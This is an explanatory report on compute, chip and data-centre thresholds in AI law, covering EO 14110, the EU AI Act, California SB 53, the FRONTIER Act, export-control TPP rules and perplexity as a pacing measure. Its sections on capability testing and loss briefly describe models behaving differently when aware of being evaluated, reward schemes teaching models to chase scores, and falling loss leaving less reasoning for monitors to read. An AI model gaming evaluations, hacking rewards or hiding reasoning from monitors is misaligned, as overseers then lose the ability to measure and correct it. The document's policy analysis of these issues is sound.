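# Compute and chip thresholds in AI law: choosing the legal vehicle, the timing and the trigger

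## What compute and chip triggers are, and the laws that can carry them

Compute and chip thresholds are numbers in law that determine which AI models, computer chips or data centres a rule covers. Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers run on specialised chips. Governments in the United States and the European Union have used the amount of arithmetic, or the speed of the chips, to choose which models and machines to oversee. The EU's AI Act places extra safety duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) operations. California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, starts at ten times that figure. American export controls set limits on the chips themselves.

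A rule based on a compute or chip threshold has four parts: a trigger, the party the rule binds, that party's duty, and a legal vehicle. The trigger is the measured condition that makes the duty apply, such as an amount of computing or a number of chips. The legal vehicle is the statute, regulation, executive order or government contract that contains the rule.

*Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes the compute trigger in the US Treasury's rule on American investment in Chinese technology companies. The rule prohibits certain transactions involving AI systems that took more than 10^25 operations to train, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. Above 10^23, investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals. The trigger depends on how much compute a model took to train, but the rule binds investors, who may know little about the training.

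### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one calculation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A person who did one every second for a year would finish about 32 million.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need roughly 400 million years to reach 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, found no agreed standard for which operations to count. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. The EU's total also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A statute that refers to "training compute" without defining it therefore invites disputes over what to count.

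Chip performance is the number of operations a chip can perform per second. The same article compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; on that analogy, chip performance is how fast the car can go. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Eight billion people each doing one sum per second would need about a day and a half to match one second of its work. US export rules measure chip performance by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The H100's TPP is about 16,000.

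Cluster capacity is the combined speed of many connected chips. The best-known legal figure is 10^20 operations per second, about the speed of 100,000 H100 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Training runs achieve only part of the theoretical speed, and at 40 per cent the cluster would take 29 days. A cluster trigger therefore covers a machine that could train a very large model, whether or not its owner does.

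### Why governments count compute

A compute trigger lets a duty begin before the model exists, because developers have to reserve chips in advance and can therefore estimate compute before training. The European Commission likewise notes, in guidelines quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, that large training runs need planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources". Regulating a model according to what it can do would be more direct, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. By then somebody may have misused or stolen the model.

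Compute is also expensive, so a compute threshold keeps small developers out of scope, and the companies it covers can usually afford to comply. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations at tens of millions of euros. Belfield estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, ten thousand times as many as its GPT-2. He argued in 2024 that regulators of frontier AI could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies.

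That advantage fades if the threshold stays fixed while the industry grows. A trigger that covered a handful of developers in 2023 can cover a sizeable part of the industry three years later. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, by the journalist Bertuzzi (2026), reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months.

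Physical hardware also appeals to regulators for three reasons, which Ansari (2026) gives in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Officials can detect large training runs by their heavy power use, governments can deny access to advanced chips, and computing operations can be counted. Training data and algorithms are much harder to control in these ways.

Compute is a rough guide to capability, since better training methods can produce a strong model from fewer operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore recommends using a threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn go further, arguing that any compute threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

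Most of these rules now in force decide who is covered by counting operations or chips as a proxy for capability. They do not test capability itself, although policy debates often call them "capability-triggered". A White House order on data-centre construction uses electricity as its proxy instead, and defines its projects as those needing more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work.

### Executive Order 14110

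President Biden created the first compute trigger of this kind when he signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful models with possible military or criminal uses. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour.

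Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order defined a large cluster as machines in a single data centre, linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

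The order drew on two older statutes. Its reporting duties for developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about securing supplies for national defence. Its cloud computing provisions relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions in a national emergency. Commerce published proposed regulations for the cloud provisions in January 2024 and for the reporting duties that September.

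President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) includes it as one line in a list of 78 cancelled orders and memoranda and gives no reason specific to compute, so the revocation is poor evidence that the trigger had failed. The evidence that it had succeeded is also weak. Ansari credits the order with showing that governments can administer compute-based reporting, but both of Commerce's regulations were still proposals when the order was revoked, and Ansari accepts that nobody had tested the reports against a company trying to evade them. California adopted the same 10^26 threshold in its frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026.

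### The EU's presumption at 10^25

The EU chose a lower number and a more flexible mechanism. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them unless the developer shows otherwise.

A lower figure helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. This is only an indication. For example, a model above that figure that can only transcribe speech would not qualify.

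A developer whose model crosses the 10^25 threshold, or who learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer then has to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and misuse. In the notification, the developer may argue that the model does not match the most advanced models or otherwise poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the Commission tells the developer so. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a developer cannot safely delay compliance while waiting for an answer.

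The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission says the criteria include capability evaluations, the number of users and the tools a model can access. This power is the closest the Act comes to a true capability trigger.

Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls the threshold initial and says that it should change as algorithms and hardware improve. The European Commission can amend it by delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts itself under powers the Act gives it. It has not yet done so, and the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026 still has 10^25, although the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and EU governments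 had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

The United Kingdom has set no such statutory number for developers. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies.

### Developers, products and compute providers

Rules with these triggers can regulate quite different things, and confusion between them causes a good deal of trouble in drafting.

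A government can set conditions on the developers who sell to it. For example, a ministry might refuse to buy AI services from any company that has not let outsiders test the models it trained with more than 10^26 operations. The condition binds only companies that want the contract, but it can cover how they train and test models that the ministry never buys.

Conditions on chips and cloud services apply to the product. A purchasing rule could require every AI chip in a government data centre to support location verification, a check that the chip is where its owner says it is. Export controls apply to sellers. The American restrictions on sales to China cover chips in two classifications, 3A090 and 4A090, which Ansari notes are defined by performance thresholds. These thresholds depend on what the chip can do, regardless of what the customer intends to run on it.

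A third approach puts duties on companies that rent out computing power, whether or not the government is a customer. The usual example is a know-your-customer duty, modelled on banking rules, that requires cloud providers to find out who their customers are and what those customers plan to do. Providers already hold much of the necessary information. Ansari lists chip-hours, types of chip and power draw among the records they keep for billing and similar purposes.

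One large technology company may train models, sell to government agencies and rent out chips, so all of these rules can apply to it. The same number can also appear in rules that bind different people, as it did in Executive Order 14110. Suppose an American company had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on a rented cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. The company would have reported the model, and the cluster's owner would have reported the cluster. The cloud provider would not have had to report the customer, because that part of the order covered only foreign customers. If the customer had been foreign, the regulations that the order called for would have required the provider to report the customer's identity and the training run.

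### The drafter's choices

Anyone who writes or judges such a rule has to work out which measured condition should bind whom, through which law, and from what date. This involves five choices, and each one limits the others.

The drafter has to decide whether to measure a model's training compute, a chip's speed, a cluster's capacity or something else. The law can also combine that measure with facts about the company. California, for instance, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

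The right level for a compute trigger depends on the duty attached to it. The general triggers described here range from 10^23 to 10^26 operations, a thousandfold difference. The Treasury asks for a notification at 10^23, while the EU uses that level only to help identify general-purpose models.

The legal vehicle determines whom the rule can reach and who can undo it. A president can revoke an executive order in one sentence. The AI Act's threshold is written into the Act itself, but the Commission can change the number by delegated act, without a new law.

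A law's timing includes its enactment date, but also when its duties begin, when regulators can enforce them and when existing models must comply. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August 2026.

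Finally, somebody has to check the compute figures. Ansari compared the AI Act, the former American order and the British arrangements, and found that all of them relied on companies' own figures and none had an independent technical means of verifying them.

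## Choosing what to measure in a model or developer

A drafter who wants to cover the most capable AI models can measure either the model or the company behind it. The usual measure for a model is training compute, and the alternative is a test of what the model can do. Companies are usually measured by how much they spend on AI and how much they earn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's management of AI risk for years.

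The measures differ in how early anyone can know the figure, who besides the developer can check it, which companies they wrongly catch or miss, and how easily a developer can stay below the threshold.

### The numbers in current laws and bills

American legislators mostly start from the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 order, and many add a test of the company's size, usually based on compute cost or revenue, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In California, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening small start-ups, according to its analysis of the bill. The final law raised the figure to $500 million.

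New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Ziosi and colleagues describe both as similar frameworks inspired by California's SB 53. None of the three states makes revenue a condition for being a frontier developer, judging by the contrast that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* draws with a federal draft, the Great American AI Act. New York's RAISE Act originally included cost figures as well as a compute figure. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* gives the cost figures as about $100 million for training a model and $5 million for some smaller models.

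The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026 and which went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It sorts developers into three tiers (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a dollar-based test that a company can meet through either compute spending or revenue.

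| Law or proposal | Status | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 operations (presumption of systemic risk) |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties if revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; figures from the 2025 bill | 10^26 operations; training costs of about $100 million, or $5 million for some smaller models |
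| FRONTIER Act, base tier | Bill | More than 10^26 operations |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Bill | Base tier, plus revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Bill | Base tier, plus revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months |
| Michigan House Bill 4668 | Bill | $100 million spent in the past year and $5 million on a single model |
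| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Proposal | $100 million of compute spending or $500 million of revenue |

The dollar figures are hard to compare directly because California counts one year of revenue, while the FRONTIER Act adds up three. The Act's $5 billion figure averages about $1.7 billion a year, and its $50 million figure averages less than $17 million a year.

### Training compute

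A developer's estimate of compute before training can fall short of the final total because developers keep modifying their models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), California's total includes the compute used for pre-training and for the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards the attempts that score well.

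The FRONTIER Act also counts these later stages, and the counting rule can determine whether the law covers a model. Suppose a company takes a model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 on RL. Pre-training alone falls short of 10^26, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

An outsider can roughly check the figure from the number of chips and the dates of the run. A developer that used 20,000 H100s for 60 days could have performed at most about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just over the American threshold. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, the total was closer to 4 × 10^25. Billing records can therefore rule out a very large run, but near the threshold an inspector also needs the developer's logs.

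Developers have some easy ways to reduce the count of operations. They can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gives it much of the larger model's ability with far fewer operations. They could also switch to integer arithmetic if a statute counted only floating-point operations, but California's law and the FRONTIER Act both count "integer or floating-point operations".

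A compute threshold can also cover too many models. Mondaq's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* repeated a forecast that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. In 2026, however, the models that the threshold misses turned out to be the more serious problem.

### Why compute has become a weaker guide to capability

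Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the most direct evidence on 4 December 2026. Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, and Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier, and many had taken far fewer operations. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives the details in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research.

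In California, a company that has trained one model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer from then on. The law requires a transparency report before the release of a new frontier model, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), but a model below the threshold doesn't count as one. A company could therefore remain subject to the law while its strongest new model required no report.

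Anthropic's disclosure has a gap concerning the compute in a single training run. If its figures leave out the compute used to generate artificial training data, which the EU counts, some of Anthropic's models have a higher total under EU rules than the disclosure implies.

An outside estimate points the same way. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, meaning that each year developers need about a sixth of the compute to reach the same level of capability. The arithmetic for a fixed threshold is simple:

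- Today, a given capability takes 10^26 operations.
- After one year, it takes 10^26 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10^25.
- After two years, it takes 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24.

A model just large enough to be covered by California's law today could thus be matched in two years by one trained with less than even the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. If the compute needed fell only threefold a year, the same capability would still take 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, slightly above the EU threshold. The sixfold figure depends partly on public estimates of training compute. McCandlish says outsiders have tended to overestimate Anthropic's compute, and if they have done so most for recent models, the real gains have been faster.

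Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the compute threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25. If progress is sixfold a year, this tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of it. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets the regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

Besides improving efficiency, developers now get much of a model's ability from RL and from inference compute, the operations a model performs each time somebody uses it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The speed-up roughly coincided with heavier use of RL and the rise of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, but the timing does not prove that either caused it.

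California's training total includes reinforcement learning, but none of the thresholds in the table counts the operations a model performs for its users. If an answer normally takes 10^15 operations and a customer lets the model reason a hundred times longer, the answer takes 10^17 operations and may be much better, but the training total stays the same.

### The case for compute as a first filter

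In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the best-known defence of these thresholds, Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is an imperfect proxy. They argue that it is suitable as an initial filter because it correlates with capability, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it, but they oppose using it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, takes much the same position.

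That argument still holds after the 2026 evidence, but it now supports a lower threshold. A filter can catch some harmless models as long as the duty that follows is light, but it should not miss the models it is meant to find. Anthropic's disclosure shows that a threshold of 10^26 now misses some of them. A lower threshold with a light duty, such as notifying a regulator, fits the argument better than a high threshold with a heavy duty. It would cover more harmless models, but for each one the developer would only have to file a form and perhaps undergo a short review.

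### Spending and revenue

Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Companies spread it across experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning, so a count of operations in one training run misses much of it. A company-wide spending test captures more. In California, which is considering something similar, the governor's expert panel recommended in November that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

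Another advantage of using money is that accountants already record it. An official can check revenue against audited accounts without knowing how a model was trained. Development spending is harder to verify because someone has to decide which salaries and chips count as AI spending. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether the company treats the cost as an expense or an investment. Money spent on testing a model for danger therefore moves a company slightly closer to the next tier.

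Revenue tests tend to lag behind a developer's growth. California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose 2027 revenue passes $500 million in March stays in the lighter tier until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act uses AI spending, recalculated every month. A developer that began spending $100 million a month on AI would reach the bill's $1 billion threshold after ten months. To reach $10 billion, it would have to average about $278 million a month for three years.

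A revenue test alone misses a well-funded company with nothing to sell yet. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the Great American AI Act for this, since its revenue tests would have left such a company with no duties however large a model it trained. The post credits the FRONTIER Act with fixing the problem, because the bill's base tier has no revenue test. But the fix is partial, because the "large" tier requires revenue above $50 million as well as $1 billion of spending. A company that had spent $3 billion and earned nothing would owe only the base tier's duties.

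A spending test has the opposite bias, favouring developers that can build a comparable model for less because they have better methods or cheap access to chips. A fixed sum of money, like a fixed amount of compute, also yields more capability each year. Supporters of the bill see the focus on big spenders as a strength. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin said that tying coverage to research investment would spare smaller innovators unnecessary federal red tape.

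Companies can game financial tests by spreading their costs and sales across several legal entities. The usual remedy is to count affiliates together, as both California and the federal FRONTIER Act do. But the FRONTIER Act's definition needs fixing. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a subsidiary that a parent owns directly, which is the most common arrangement.

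### Combining tests

Whether a law joins its tests with "and" or "or" matters as much as the numbers. If a company must meet two tests to be covered, it can avoid the law by staying below either threshold, but if one test is enough, it has to stay below both.

An established company with $2 billion in annual revenue, whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, would have no obligations under California's law or the FRONTIER Act because it has never crossed the compute threshold. In Europe, the same model would be presumed to pose systemic risk, and the revenue half of the Americans for Responsible Innovation test would cover the company.

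A start-up with no revenue might spend $300 million on compute and train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. California would treat it as a frontier developer but exempt it from the heaviest duties, and the FRONTIER Act would put it in the base tier. The "or" test would cover it because of its spending.

An "and" test suits duties that are expensive to comply with, where the main worry is burdening a small company, while an "or" test is better for inexpensive duties, where the main worry is missing a developer that should be covered. Many retailers and banks earn more than $500 million, and some train small models for their own use, so a statute that uses revenue as an alternative trigger has to say what kind of AI development brings a company within its scope.

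### Testing capability directly

A capability test would avoid most of these proxy problems, but its results come only after training and depend on the tester's access and skill.

The evaluation group METR ran into the problem of access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely. Those conclusions may be enough for a public report, but a legal trigger needs a result that a court can examine and the developer can contest.

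Tests also become less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If a statute named a benchmark and a pass mark, most new models might soon exceed the mark, and the test would no longer separate the strongest from the rest. The test may also miss a dangerous ability that nobody thought to look for.

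A developer can lower a model's score by testing it carelessly, without the tools or extra reasoning time it needs to do its best work. Good behaviour in a test is also harder to interpret when the model shows awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic found that its strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, showed more of this awareness than the other three models it compared.

Legislators have therefore mostly required capability tests after the trigger is met. The California committee's amendments required developers to set capability thresholds in their own safety plans and to disclose when a model exceeded them. The FRONTIER Act has a similar provision for large developers. Under both, compute and money determine who must test, and developers use the results to decide what to do next. Among the laws in the table, only the EU's also allows a model's capabilities to bring it under the law,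 because the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that falls between compute and a capability test. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for comparing models by how well they predict text.

A language model reads a passage and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half every time, its loss is about 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. Developers measure loss after pre-training, on text they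 kept out of the training data.

OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that model. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

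The proposal would have developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. One milestone might be developing a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

For pacing AI development, pretraining loss has advantages over compute as a measure. A better training method lowers the loss even when the number of operations stays the same, so the measure reflects efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses. Pretraining loss also gives a warning before reinforcement learning begins, and it remains useful for much longer than benchmarks do.

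Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses. Companies use different test data, nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It also doesn't measure progress outside pre-training, such as reasoning. The published losses are 0.237 for Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's measure and 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's, but these figures cannot show which model predicts text better because the measures differ.

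Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return, but objected to loss as the basis for a limit. The objection with the firmest evidence concerns RL. Anthropic scores models on its own version of Epoch AI's combined index, and 机器之心 gives the results:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
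| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A regulator who tracked only that measure would have missed most of the progress between the two models.

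California's measure of compute counts what is used for reinforcement learning but doesn't reflect better training methods, while loss reflects better methods in pre-training but misses reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also argues that a binding limit on loss would be easy to game. A developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product by changing how it winds down pre-training or by training partly towards a different goal. This would cost almost nothing, because customers do not pay for a low loss. To look weaker on a broad index of finished models, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors could more easily catch the lie.

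The last objection is that a cap on pre-training would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier RL, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Flawed reward schemes can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developers intended. Kaplan cites automated audits of four Claude models, in which scores for misaligned behaviour fell as the base model grew, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is thin because it covers only four models from one company, and the best-behaved was also the one most aware of being tested, as Kaplan acknowledges.

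However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor. The two companies' views of a loss limit differ mainly on whether the monitoring models will keep up.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models' capabilities, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI also wanted other measurements alongside perplexity, so the disagreement is largely about how much to rely on loss.

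Both companies are discussing limits that developers would adopt themselves. To put a loss figure into law, a legislature would need a common test text that no developer had trained on, and a regulator or auditor with access to the model before reinforcement learning began. Until those exist, a duty to report loss to a regulator is easier to draft than a limit on loss.

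## Setting a chip or data-centre threshold

A hardware threshold avoids the difficulty of measuring a model. Chips have published specifications, data centres have electricity meters, and the chips and data centres exist before a training run starts. But the regulator learns only what someone could do with the hardware, not how they use it.

The United States adopted such a threshold in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department export rule, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the total processing performance of all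 the chips counted.

### The available units

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | Whether a product is advanced enough to control | How many chips the buyer has |
| Number of chips | The size of an installation, which an inspector can count | Differences in speed between chips |
| Aggregate TPP | The combined speed of a mixed collection of chips | Memory, network links and hours of use |
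| Operations per second of a cluster | The speed of one connected machine | Work spread over separate clusters |
| Network bandwidth | Whether chips can work together on one training run | Jobs that need little communication between chips |
| Electrical load | The physical size of a site | What the machines do, and how efficiently |

Most hardware rules combine several of these. Under the American export controls, a chip falls into the strictest class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92 (Mondaq, *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips*, 2025). Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon. The density limit stops manufacturers from avoiding the first limit by selling several small, dense chips instead of one large one.

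Neither figure reflects memory speed, which matters a great deal when a finished model answers users. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a memory measure to one of its tests. Chips bound for China could qualify for case-by-case review if their TPP was below 21,000 and their total memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

### From 12,000,000 TPP to about 760 chips

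The term TPP entered the controls in October 2023 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula counts multiply-accumulate steps, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Each step is two operations:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × bit length

The fastest version of Nvidia's H100 can perform about 494.5 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, or 989 trillion operations. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. The chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so the 8-bit calculation gives almost the same TPP. If the results differ between formats, the highest one counts.

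Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The American definition uses the ordinary, dense speed. A statute that didn't specify which speed to use would leave room for dispute, because a chip's sparse speed is double its dense speed.

Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP by the H100's 15,824 gives 758.3, so the 759th H100 crosses the threshold. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the number at roughly 760. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's figure of about 750, which matches rounding the H100's TPP to 16,000. An earlier American rule, which Commerce never enforced and has now rescinded, implied much the same conversion. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equated that rule's quota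 of 790,000,000 TPP per country with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP each.

### What a cluster at the threshold could train

For H100s, the calculation can start from the threshold itself:

- 12,000,000 TPP ÷ 16 bits = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17.
- At 40 per cent of that speed, the chips perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second.
- Ninety days last about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

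At the same rate, the cluster would reach the legal thresholds for training compute as follows:

| Training compute | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | 4 days |
| 10^24 operations | 39 days |
| 10^25 operations | 386 days |
| 10^26 operations | 10.6 years |

These figures assume that the developer trains with 16-bit numbers, puts every chip on one run, links the chips fast enough to keep them busy and never stops for repairs. They also assume that the chips achieve 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. At 30 per cent, 10^25 operations would take about 17 months, and at 50 per cent about ten. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve the times if the chips still achieved 40 per cent.

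So the threshold is far below what a developer would need for a 10^26-operation model. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that training efficiency is improving sixfold a year. If that continues, a 90-day run on this cluster in two years could match a model that takes about 8 × 10^25 operations to train today. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, the run could match a model that takes about 2 × 10^25.

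ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as useful for frontier training, and points out that the American threshold is low enough to also cover large deployments of finished models. Generating text usually keeps chips less busy than training does. But even if the chips ran at 10 per cent of their theoretical speed and each answer took 10^15 operations, a cluster at the threshold could produce 75 answers a second, or about 6.5 million a day.

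Some leases are far above the threshold. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November. If those chips were H100s, the lease was for more than 130 times the threshold. The exact threshold therefore matters mostly to medium-sized customers and to anyone hoping to split a large order into small ones.

### The older cluster test

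At 16-bit precision, Executive Order 14110's cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals 1.6 billion TPP, about 133 times the 2026 figure. The different duties help explain the gap. The order required owners to report machines that could train a 10^26-operation model within weeks, while the new rule is meant to limit foreign companies' access to far less computing power.

The order did not specify a bit length, so an owner counting 8-bit operations would have reached 10^20 with about 50,500 H100s, while one counting 16-bit operations could have owned twice as many before having to report. Multiplying by bit length, as TPP does, removes most of that ambiguity.

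The order's requirement for networking faster than 100 gigabits per second did little to narrow its reach, because builders of H100 clusters commonly give each chip a 400-gigabit connection.

### Electrical load in the UK bill

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in August 2026, measures a data centre by its rated IT load, the electrical power it can supply to its computing equipment. As introduced, the bill set the threshold at one megawatt, or ten for a data centre that a company runs only for its own use. The bill is meant to keep essential services running, so the threshold is the same whether a data centre runs AI chips or stores a bank's payment records.

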